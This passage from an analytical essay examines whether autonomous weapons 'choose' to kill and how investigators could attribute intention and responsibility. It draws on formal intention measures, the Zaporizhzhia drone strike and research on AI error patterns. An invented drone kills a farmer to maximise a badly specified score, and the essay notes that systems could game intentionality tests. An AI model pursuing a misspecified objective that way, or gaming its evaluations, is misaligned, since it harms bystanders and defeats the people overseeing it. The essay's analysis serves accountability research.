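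| Acting on reasons it could revise | Change what it believes and values, and so what it pursues, in the light of experience | A child soldier |
| Acting as a morally answerable agent | Understand the moral significance of what it does, so that others can fairly blame or punish it | An adult soldier |

Sparrow compares military robots to child soldiers. Children who fight in wars make many decisions of their own, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But the children do not grasp the full moral dimensions of what they do, so it is not appropriate to punish them. Sparrow expects military robots to end up in the same uneasy position, too autonomous to be mere tools but unable to answer for their actions.

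Sparrow argues that a machine can be answerable only if it can be punished, which requires that it can suffer. Its suffering must be such that people who punished it and then discovered it was innocent would feel they had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense. Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever meet this condition. The condition is very demanding, and someone who thinks that blame is mainly about understanding reasons could reject it.

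The word "autonomy" adds to the confusion because philosophers and roboticists use it differently. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, explains that to a philosopher autonomy means moral agency and free will. Arkin writes that no robot has these, and none will for quite some time, if ever. To a roboticist, autonomy means that people have delegated decisions to a machine they programmed beforehand. So an engineer who calls a weapon autonomous means that it can select among options, or at most pursue a goal, but a philosopher may take this to mean that the weapon could be held responsible for its acts. Official definitions of autonomous weapons are closer to the roboticist's usage.

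Arkin also compares a robot with a soldier, since both receive missions from a commander and must follow the rules of engagement. The comparison holds only in part, because a soldier can recognise an unlawful order as wrong even if no instructor ever mentioned that kind of order, while Arkin's ethical governor could block an unlawful attack only if someone had encoded a constraint that covered it.

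### The case that weapons do not choose

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Michael Robillard (2017) summarises the argument of the journal article "No Such Thing as Killer Robots". Either a weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it is not. Such an agent can guide itself by moral reasons and evidence, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests. If a weapon were such an agent, we might seriously wrong it by switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars. If it is not, either people caused the harm through the procedures they wrote or the harm was a genuine accident.

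Robillard thinks we should judge an autonomous weapon as we would any other social institution, and that it makes no moral difference whether software or office workers carry out a set of decision procedures. On this view, the planner killed the farmer in roughly the sense that a badly written claims policy denies a patient medicine. Nobody would say the policy chose to do so, and investigators would ask who drafted it.

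This argument usefully challenges anyone who says that a drone chose to kill, because few of them worry about the drone's rights. But Robillard's definition combines abilities that can exist separately. Child soldiers, for example, have rights and respond to reasons, yet cannot bear full responsibility for what they do. Robillard also says that a weapon with real autonomy would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy, which seems to make autonomy a matter of degree rather than either/or.

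The case against machine choice can rest on where the goals come from, without the either/or. People chose the score that the planner uses. The planner can change its route, its timing and even its victim, but it cannot assess whether a quiet road is worth a man's life, because it has no other standard to weigh the score against. Lundgren and Wood's view that machines have so far only executed processes supports the same conclusion.

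This is convincing about the planner but less so about newer systems. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes AI agents with lasting memory that interpret an objective, break it into smaller goals and adapt their strategy over time. Suppose an army told such a system to "keep the road safe". The system would have to work out whom the road should be safe for, and whether a farmer with a spade is a threat or someone to protect. It would then have settled part of its own goal, which is some way towards acting on reasons it could revise, although a person still gave the order.

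### The case that goals are enough

We ordinarily require much less than moral agency to say that something chose. We say that a fox chooses which hen to take, though we don't hold it morally responsible. Himmelreich calls autonomous weapons "merely minimal agents", which can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible for their actions. Computer programs and groups such as companies are other plausible examples, and Himmelreich notes that animals also fit the description.

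There are two ways to defend this view. Functionalists hold that a belief or an intention is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, so a computer state that plays the role of an intention is an intention. The other defence, which is close to Dennett's view, is less demanding and holds that a system has intentions if it is efficient to attribute them to it.

The planner shows how such descriptions help. If the farmer walks behind a wall, engineers cannot predict what the drone will do from its flight limits, but its goal of keeping him off the road suggests that it will fly round the wall. To predict the mistake of the drone with the broken camera, the engineers would need to know about the blurred lens, and relying on the drone's goal of attacking armed people would mislead them.

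Describing a weapon as having goals is useful only if it predicts something that a simple rule does not. This test answers the objection that we can describe almost anything as having goals. Saying that a mine wants to kill whoever steps on it adds no predictions to the rule that it explodes under pressure, and the mine will not look for another way to reach someone who walks around it. The planner passes the test, which is enough to justify the label "machine choice". This is not a reason to blame the drone, and Himmelreich does not think it is.

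The sense people accept can affect the moral case against autonomous weapons. *Robots and respect* examines the objection that these weapons fail to respect the humanity of the people they kill. The strongest form of the objection succeeds only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which people kill, the objection depends on social conventions about what respect requires, although the paper still considers it strong enough to support a ban. Opponents therefore have a reason to describe the weapons themselves as the killers.

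### The intention quotient

If the test is whether a weapon acted for a goal, investigators need a way to detect this. Some older AI programs stored their intentions explicitly, so an investigator could read them in the code. Modern machine-learned software usually contains no such record. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures how closely a machine's behaviour resembles that of a machine built to cause the harm.

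They start with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A program then calculates three probabilities that the harm will occur. P_agent is the probability under the machine's actual policy, while P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that any available policy could give. From these they calculate two numbers:

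Intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Scope of agency = P_max − P_min

A quotient of 1 means the machine did as much to bring about the harm as any available policy could, and 0 means it did as much as possible to avoid it. The scope measures how much difference the machine's policy could have made.

Suppose the patrol drone has just seen the farmer, and under its policy he has a 0.80 probability of dying. A policy designed to kill him would raise this only to 0.85, because some shots miss. The safest policy would still leave it at 0.05, because there are bombs beside the road. The quotient is (0.80 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or about 0.94, and the scope is 0.80. The table compares this with three other invented cases.

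| Case | P_agent | P_min | P_max | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone fires at the farmer | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| A more careful drone | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| The farmer is already standing on a bomb | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| The drone fires, but the comparison leaves out policies of never firing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

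The farmer on the bomb will probably die whatever the drone does, so we learn little about the drone from a high quotient. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore require a minimum scope before they draw any conclusion. When they analyse a series of moments, they also give more weight to those in which the machine had more influence.

The last row shows that the verdict can depend on which policies investigators include in the comparison. An army might argue that a drone that never fires is not a realistic alternative. In their tests, Cano Córdoba and colleagues left out cars that stop when no pedestrian is near, because a car that never moves is perfectly safe but useless. In the invented case, excluding the drone that never fires lowers the scope below 0.5, the minimum they used, so the verdict changes from evidence of intention to insufficient evidence, even though the drone under investigation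 did exactly the same thing.

### Testing the quotient on a car

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian at a crossing, where a parked truck had blocked the view and the road was slippery. Only if the scope was at least 0.5 did they count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention, or one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The collision had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18, which was not enough to decide.

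They then added new scenarios five at a time, varying how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. After 20 variations, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope had reached 0.50, so the method found evidence that the car had intended the collision. In a comparison of three driving programs, the final quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. The result for the program with 0.53 was still undecided after 100 scenarios.

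The researchers wrote the programs behind these results by hand, according to Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). The highest-scoring program was written to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it had the opportunity, the undecided one to drive recklessly and ignore the pedestrian, and the lowest-scoring one to drive cautiously. Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices". The experiment therefore shows only that the method can recover intentions that the researchers had built into the programs, in a small world with a top speed of five metres per second and three possible actions. Cano Córdoba says that a fuller validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of intention.

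The undecided program may be the most relevant one for weapons. Cano Córdoba suggests that scores in the middle of the range can indicate negligence or recklessness, because a reckless driver behaves the same way whether or not a pedestrian is vulnerable. A drone that ignores bystanders might also score in the middle, and "undecided" would then be a misleading description of it.

To use the method on a real weapon, investigators would need an accurate model of the battlefield and a description of the weapon's policy in that model's terms. If the policy is a neural network, someone has to translate it into those terms first. For a killing beside a road at dawn, much of the information needed to build the model might not exist.

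Even with a perfect model, a system can score high because it misreads the scene. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that reads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80. It accelerates to 80 wherever the limit is 30, which counts as evidence of intentional speeding even though the car is trying to obey the signs. By the same reasoning, a drone that mistook every spade for a rifle could score as high for farmers' deaths as one whose planner aimed to remove farmers.

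Cano Córdoba defends the result by arguing that such a car is "functionally equivalent" to one that speeds on purpose, at least for everyone else on the road. This is a fair reason to take both cars off the road, but they need different repairs, as did the drone with the blurred lens and the drone with the planner. To tell the two cars apart, investigators have to find out how the machine interpreted the scene, which the quotient leaves out.

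### Would it have fired anyway?

The quotient can also be high for harm that is only a side effect. Suppose a drone destroys an ammunition truck and kills a farmer standing beside it. The drone's policy made his death about as likely as any policy could, so the quotient for his death is high, even if the drone would have fired in the same way at a truck with nobody near it. The method does vary the circumstances, but it considers only scenarios that end in the same harm, which excludes those without the farmer.

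Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a definition that handles this case. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have performed the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. They assume the agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest expected value for it. The drone would still have attacked the truck if the farmer had been about to die anyway, so it did not intend his death.

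The result is different for the planner. Suppose it earns ten points for a quiet hour and loses one for each shot. If it fires, the farmer dies, the road stays quiet and it earns nine points. If it keeps circling, he crosses the road and it earns nothing, so it fires. If the farmer had been about to drop dead anyway, circling would have earned ten points and firing nine, so the drone would not have fired. Its only reason to shoot was to bring about his death, which means that it intended to kill him.

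This simple test can miss outcomes that an agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a bomber who wants two people dead and would have planted the bomb to kill either one. The bomber would have gone ahead even if one of them could not be harmed, so the test would find that neither death was intended. They solve this by considering the two deaths together. This change matters for weapons whose score combines several objectives, because otherwise the test could find that the weapon intended none of them.

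A harder problem is that the answer depends on how the case is described. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. The person who pulls the lever intends to hit the man, and also intends his death if the model treats the collision and the death as a single event, but not if it treats them as separate events. Similarly, if the farmer falls wounded and dies an hour later, the planner intended only to wound him under a model that separates the wound from the death. The drone's manufacturer would presumably prefer that model, since it makes the death unintended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which model is right, but suggest that a single event is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without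 killing him. It seems right to treat most missile strikes the same way.

This approach handles misreadings better than the quotient does, because it starts from what the agent believed. A drone that mistook the farmer for a fighter intended to kill a fighter. But investigators have to know the drone's beliefs and values to apply the definition. They could look up the planner's points, but a learned network may contain no such list. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) also defines intention by an agent's reasons for its decision, and shows how to use that definition to infer the intentions of language models, and of systems trained by trial and error, from their behaviour. It relates intention to instrumental goals, such as the farmer's death, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else.

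### Rating the machine instead of the act

Chiappetta and Mahari rate a whole system rather than a single act. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives it 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or a stable objective;
- foresight about consequences;
- volition, meaning action that it starts without a specific instruction;
- temporal commitment, or persistence after interruptions;
- coherence between its means and its ends.

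The average determines an intentionality level from 0 to 4, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. If evaluators gave the planner 4 for purpose, 2 for volition and 3 for everything else, its average would be 3.0, just enough for level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari do not want systems to reach the highest levels by default, and they recommend human approval of high-impact actions in fields such as autonomous weapons.

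How far a machine pursues goals depends on design decisions about its memory, ability to plan and freedom to act. For example, a drone assigned to keep a road quiet might discover that killing farmers achieves this. To prevent that, an army could limit how far ahead the drone plans. The drone would probably be less capable, but the army would know which capability it had given up.

The test is less useful for classifying a particular death, because a broken lens can still cause a level 3 drone to kill someone. The average can also hide how dangerous a weapon is. A weapon with full marks for purpose, foresight and volition but none for commitment or coherence would average 2.4 and count as level 2, though it might need only a moment to do serious harm. Chiappetta and Mahari call the test a proposal that nobody has yet validated and warn that systems could game it.

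They also say that the test does not attribute consciousness or moral agency to a machine. The same limit applies to the intention quotient. A chess program that always chose the best move toward checkmate would score a perfect 1, but the score would not show that the program was morally responsible for its moves.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests why engineers might try to build a machine that is closer to being answerable. It argues that a robot that has to tell combatants from noncombatants must respond well to new social situations, and that people do this partly by listening to moral criticism. A useful military robot would therefore have to interpret blame and respond to it properly. This is plausible for a robot that works among people at a checkpoint, though less so for a drone that sees them only from above. But a robot could learn to adjust to blame,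 as a drone adjusts to wind, without deserving it. Sparrow would still ask whether punishing the robot by mistake would wrong it.

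## How investigators can tell the explanations apart

To find out what a weapon was pursuing, investigators need evidence about its software, but a drone that explodes destroys much of that evidence. After a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, Ukrainian investigators had more evidence than usual because other drones of the same type had failed to explode.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

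The first reports were partly wrong. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* cited an official statement that a drone had hit a petrol station and killed two people. IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reported one death and quoted the regional governor, who said that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since morning. The death toll later rose to three. The drone had missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

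*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), published in the New York Times on 24 August, gave the fullest account of the strike. It draws on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and they carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate by landmarks. They could also read code showing what kinds of target it was trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

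From these findings, the investigators inferred that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, 14 kilometres from the front line. They also inferred that near the station its software chose the exact target, "most likely propane tanks" in Kramer's words, and that the drone then failed to clear the apartment building on its approach.

Most of the findings also fit other explanations. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna might simply be flying a preprogrammed route. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also emit no radio signals, so investigators have to check for a cable spool. The computer doesn't prove that the drone selected its own targets, because it may only have been used for navigation. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*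 explains that a related Russian drone, the V2U, can use a camera and a Jetson computer to navigate by preloaded images.

The code is the best evidence, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need a list of things to attack. But code shows what a drone could do, not necessarily what it did in its last few seconds.

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody steered the drone in flight | No antennas, no radio signals from the group | Strong inference |
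| It carried a Jetson Orin | Officials' account of the wreckage; photographs of two similar drones | Observation, but outsiders can check it only for the similar drones |
| The computer held terrain images and target types | Officials' reading of the unencrypted module | Observation by one side in the war |
| People sent it to a particular petrol station | Statements by experts and officials | Inference, probably from the images and the route |
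| Its software chose the propane tanks | Tanks among the target types in the code | Inference |
| It missed | It hit a wall near the station | The impact is an observation, the intended target an inference |

Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that unencrypted modules came from both this attack and intact test drones.

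The Ukrainian account is probably right. Three days before the strike, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister warned of such drones in the city (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). The warning makes the finding more plausible, but it also means that investigators knew what they might find.

Later accounts were less cautious. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". People had selected the station, and the drone did not strike it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, had called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) made the claim broader, reporting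 that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The broader claim is wrong if land mines count, since they also kill without a human in the loop.

### Asking the three questions

Nobody has published a specification for the drone, so outsiders can't check whether it met one. If the specification required the drone to clear buildings on the way to its target, hitting the wall was a malfunction. But the designers may have accepted that some drones would crash, in which case this may have been one of the expected crashes. An experimental weapon may not even have a stated error rate, and an outsider could then say little more than "poor aim".

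The people who sent the drone gave up control of it at launch, because it had no link through which a responsible person could then have directed or stopped it.

Investigators can ask whether the harm followed from what the drone was targeting. Its software was probably targeting propane tanks, so there was machine selection, at least in the weak sense of picking one object over another. But these three people died because the drone missed. With an accurate picture of the buildings, it would presumably have flown around them and hit the tanks. The three might then have survived, but an explosion among propane tanks at a working petrol station could have killed others.

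People had already made the most important decisions when they picked a petrol station in a large city, trained the software to look for propane tanks and sent the drone without a link. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. The reason for choosing these targets is unclear, but several attacks on petrol stations in one day do not look like a navigation error. Whoever launched the drone could foresee that civilians would be nearby.

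The case therefore involved poor aim, surrendered control, machine selection and human choice. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both descriptions are fair, since people chose the station and the type of object, and the software chose the tank. Kushnikov's is more useful to an investigator because it points to whoever programmed the drone.

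### A general procedure

The same questions can guide an investigation of any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Facts that do not depend on a theory of the software are a sensible place for investigators to start.

1. Establish what happened. Investigators identify the weapon, the point of impact and the dead, and check whether the weapon fired at all.
2. Compare the weapon with its specification. They test the camera, the gun and the classifier, and check that the software is the version the army approved. Measuring a low error rate takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a classifier errs less than once in 2,000 cases, testers need about 6,000 varied images of unarmed people without a single mistake.
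3. Reconstruct the orders and the state of the link. They compare the base's record of what it sent with the weapon's record of what it received. In the lost-recall version of the farmer's death, the recall order appears only in the base's record.
4. Look for interference. Signs include orders that the base never sent, a recorded position that suddenly jumps, and program files that differ from the approved ones.
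5. Replay the sensor data many times.
6. Replay it with the scene correctly labelled.

For a replay, engineers disconnect the gun and feed the recorded images, positions and orders into the weapon's own computer, or into an identical one if the original was destroyed. Many classifiers always give the same image the same score, so repeating the recording unchanged would prove little. Engineers therefore vary the timing slightly and add a little noise to the images. If the computer gives the command to fire nearly every time, the cause lies in the software, the recording or lasting damage to the computer. If it rarely does, either the decision was very close to the threshold or the cause was something the recording did not capture, such as a loose connector.

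In the final test, engineers bypass the classifier and give the rest of the software a correct description of the scene, in this case an unarmed man digging with a spade. If the weapon holds fire, it had misread the scene. If it still fires, its objective, rules or orders are at fault. The table lists the expected results for the six versions of the farmer's death.

| Version | Plain replay | Replay with correct labels | Further evidence |
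|---|---|---|---|
| Broken camera | Fires | Holds fire | Holds fire when engineers film the scene again with a sound lens |
| Classifier error | Fires | Holds fire | Still fires when they film it again in the same low sun |
| Takeover | Fires | Fires | Holds fire without the enemy's order |
| Lost recall | Fires | Fires | Holds fire if the recall order arrives |
| Planner | Fires | Fires | Holds fire if engineers remove the points for a quiet road |
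| Commander | Fires | Fires | What the commander knew about the farmers |

All six drones fire in the plain replay, so it rules out a passing electrical fault but little else. The blurred lens is a malfunction, but the recording contains the blur, so a drone with a working lens will make the same mistake when the recording is replayed to it. Investigators need interviews and paperwork for the commander's case, because no test of the drone can establish what a person knew.

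Some weapons have no separate classifier to bypass, because a single neural network turns images directly into steering commands. Engineers can edit the images instead. If the weapon doesn't fire when they paint out the spade but still fires when they paint out a tree, that is evidence that the spade contributed to the shot. This evidence is weaker than the result of bypassing a classifier with a correct label, because editing the images can also confuse the network in new ways.

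Investigators could run the same tests on a drone like the one at Zaporizhzhia if its computer had stored its camera images. Hindustan Times describes the Russian approach as a narrow classifier trained to recognise one class of object. Such software has no category for people, so it would attack the tanks no matter how carefully engineers labelled the bystanders. The fault would lie with the rules and the people who wrote them. Investigators who could also model the scene might calculate an intention quotient, but the replay tests do not need one.

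### Weighing a result

A replay alone rarely shows which explanation is right. Investigators can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the replay's result should change their minds. They multiply the probability they first gave each explanation by the probability of that result if the explanation were true, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a drone has killed someone and investigators are considering three explanations. Based on earlier accidents, they give a random fault a probability of 0.6, interference 0.3 and a settled policy 0.1 (these figures are invented). A settled policy means that the software reliably fires in response to such a scene. The investigators replay the recording 100 times on the drone's own computer, and the software fires at least 90 times.

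A settled policy would very probably produce that result. A random fault would produce it less often, because the fault would have to leave lasting damage in the computer or a flaw in the recording. Interference would produce it least often, because the enemy's signal is usually missing from the recording.

| Explanation | Before the test | Probability of the result | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
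| Random fault | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Interference | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Settled policy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by 0.30 gives the last column. The probability of a settled policy has tripled, but a random fault is still twice as likely. It would therefore be too early for an investigator to conclude that the drone "does it every time" and blame the software.

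Suppose the investigators then play the recording to a second drone, which also fires. If that result has a probability of 0.1 under a random fault, 0.1 under interference and 0.9 under a settled policy, the updated probabilities are about 0.18 for a random fault, 0.03 for interference and 0.79 for a settled policy. These figures assume that a random fault would usually be in the first drone's computer. If the fault was in the lens, both drones received the same blurred images, and investigators would learn almost nothing from the second test.

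The conclusion also depends on the starting figures. Someone who began by thinking the three explanations equally likely would have put the probability of a settled policy at 0.69 after the first test alone. A manufacturer and a victim's family will probably start from different figures. Investigators can avoid some argument over these figures by publishing how many times more probable the first result was under one explanation than another. It was three times as probable under a settled policy as under a random fault, and readers can apply that ratio to their own starting figures.

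The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation is true. The lost recall involved both jamming and a settled rule about what to do when the link went silent, so it would need a separate line in the calculation. A settled policy is also not enough to show machine choice, because the classifier error and the planner would both lead the weapon to fire reliably. Investigators can tell those two apart by checking whether the system labelled its targets correctly.

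### Systematic and incoherent errors

Recent AI research uses repeated trials in a similar way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave the same model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour differs between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

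If a weapon should have held fire, we can score each replay as 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. If it fires in a proportion p of replays, its average squared error is p, made up of a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). The error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the average squared error, is therefore 1 − p. A drone that fires in 95 of 100 replays scores 0.05, so its error is systematic, while one that fires in 5 of 100 scores 0.95. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different measure of error, but found similar patterns with several measures.

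Hägele and colleagues tested language models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

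If the same holds for weapons that plan over long missions, investigators will need many replays. A drone that fires in none of 30 replays might still fire in nearly 10% of such cases. The finding also gives some support to the view that most wrongful killings by machines will be accidents. But it comes from language models answering questions, and may not apply to a small classifier looking for propane tanks, which does no long reasoning.

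Hägele and colleagues also say that the goals in their tasks were not badly specified in any meaningful way. They worry that a badly specified goal would come to cause most of the error as models improve. The patrol drone's planner has a badly specified goal, so a more capable planner with the same goal would kill the farmer more reliably.

A systematic error also does not have to come from a wrong goal, as the classifier error shows. The split therefore helps investigators distinguish a passing fault from a settled policy, but it cannot replace the correctly labelled replay.

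Separating bias from variance also helps with repairs. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. An army could make a drone classify a person several times before firing, which would prevent some erratic shots but would not protect the farmer if the planner's goal was to get him off the road.

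### Missing evidence

Engineers can run a replay without understanding the network inside the weapon. They may learn that the weapon does not fire when the spade is removed, but not which features of the spade mattered, so they cannot be sure that it would also hold fire if the spade were replaced with a hoe.

Investigators will often be unable to run a replay, because an explosion may have destroyed the computer or its makers may have encrypted it. The Zaporizhzhia findings depended on Russia having left the module readable. Now that they are public, Russia has a good reason to encrypt the next one.

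Photographs of a weapon are poor evidence of whether a person or the software chose the target. Hindustan Times points out that a drone whose pilot picks the target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own, and differ only in its software and in whether a person made the final decision. A treaty that allowed one and banned the other would depend on evidence that investigators would probably recover only from wreckage after a strike.

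The evidence may also be split between enemies. Ukraine has the wreckage, while Russia has the specification, the training images and the launch orders. Ukrainian investigators can establish what the software was set to detect, but probably not what error rate anyone had approved. Russian investigators could look up the approved error rate, but they would need Ukraine's help to examine the drone.

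### Who supplies the label

A dispute over an American drone shows how interested parties can shape the record, although it concerns a training injury, not an attack. *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (Jeans, 2026) reports on Shield AI, a defence company whose V-BAT drone takes off and lands vertically. After a propeller partly severed a US Navy official's fingers, the company added new landing gear and warning stickers. On 12 May 2026, a V-BAT propeller cut off two fingers of a Romanian navy official during a company training exercise on a boat off Texas.

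Shield AI told Reuters that the cause was "a violation of established safety procedures, not from a product defect", but did not say which procedure was violated. Romania's defence ministry, which was still investigating, said it was too early to draw conclusions about fault. The company may be right, but a procedural violation and a product defect can both contribute to an injury. Someone can break a safety rule near a propeller that a better design would have kept away from people's hands. A second injury of this kind is a reason to re-examine the design.

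Jacob Miller, a former product manager at Shield AI, alleges in a whistleblower complaint that the company falsified or removed data in its reports on mishaps. He also alleges that the company told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. Shield AI says it believes Miller's claims lack merit. Miller also has an interest in the dispute, because he has sued the company over his firing. If the allegation about Greece is true, a later investigator who trusted the company's description could wrongly attribute the pilot's mistakes or skill to the software.

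Even the crash figures depend on who reports them and which fleet they cover. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that crashes during testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet within 18 months. The company said its customers had had only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025. Both figures could be correct, but a buyer who saw only the second would have a poor idea of how often the aircraft fails in testing.

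### The duty to investigate

States cannot leave this work to manufacturers, because customary international humanitarian law obliges states to investigate war crimes that their forces or nationals may have committed, or that may have occurred on their territory, and to prosecute suspects where appropriate. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 also require each state to search for people of any nationality suspected of the most serious violations, called grave breaches, and either try them or hand them over to another state that will. An additional treaty of 1977 requires states to make their commanders report breaches by the people under them.

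In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case for violating the laws of war, combined with intentional murder, according to IRTAFAX. They opened it before anyone had publicly established how the drone chose its target. Russia has a duty to investigate its own forces, and it holds the documents that Ukraine lacks.

The duty to investigate depends on a suspicion that someone committed a war crime, and an early label can remove that suspicion. If an army calls the farmer's death a malfunction on the first morning, it may send the drone to a workshop and never ask what the commander knew. Technicians might then replace the lens and erase the memory. It would be safer to preserve the weapon and its records after every unexplained civilian death and decide on the label later.

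Outsiders sometimes have to press for an inquiry. Democratic lawmakers in the US wrote to defence officials about the possibility that weak AI governance had led to faulty military operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

Better records from weapons would make investigators' work easier. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. In a weapon, it could store the camera images, the classifier's scores, the options the planner compared, every order the weapon received and the state of the communications link. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since an hour of compressed video at five megabits a second takes about 2.25 gigabytes.

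Engineers can realistically make such recorders reveal tampering but not prevent it, although people call them tamper-proof. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The owner could still recalculate the whole chain, so an independent body has to hold copies of the codes. A drone without a communications link could not send codes during its flight, but the army could deposit the codes for the drone's software and orders before launch.

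Armies have reasons to resist installing recorders. A recorder strong enough to survive an explosion adds weight and cost to a cheap drone, and an enemy who finds it can study how the weapon works. Encryption would prevent that, but it would also shut out investigators from the victims' side, who had the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia. A neutral body could hold the key and release it only after a suspected war crime, but both sides would have to trust that body during a war. States dropped traceability from the UN text in September, which did nothing to make such an arrangement more likely.

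## Who is morally responsible under each finding

Investigators may establish that the patrol drone mistook a spade for a rifle and still not know who, if anyone, is to blame for the farmer's death. Some philosophers argue that nobody will be to blame once weapons are autonomous enough. They call this a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias named the gap in a 2004 article about learning machines. According to Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2015), Matthias's gap arises when designers build a system to adapt to its surroundings, so that nobody can fully predict what it will do.

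Sparrow, whose imaginary aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers, gives the best-known argument that such a gap makes autonomous weapons wrong to use:

1. In a just war, someone must be fairly answerable for the deaths, above all those of civilians.
2. Unless they were negligent, the programmers are not answerable for what an autonomous weapon does.
3. The commander who sent it is not answerable either, because orders influence its actions without determining them.
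4. Nor is the weapon, because nobody can punish it.
5. Using such a weapon will therefore cause deaths for which nobody is answerable, which is wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly on grounds of respect, arguing that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and the reasons for the killing. Courts also cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, and objects only to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to identify anyone responsible.

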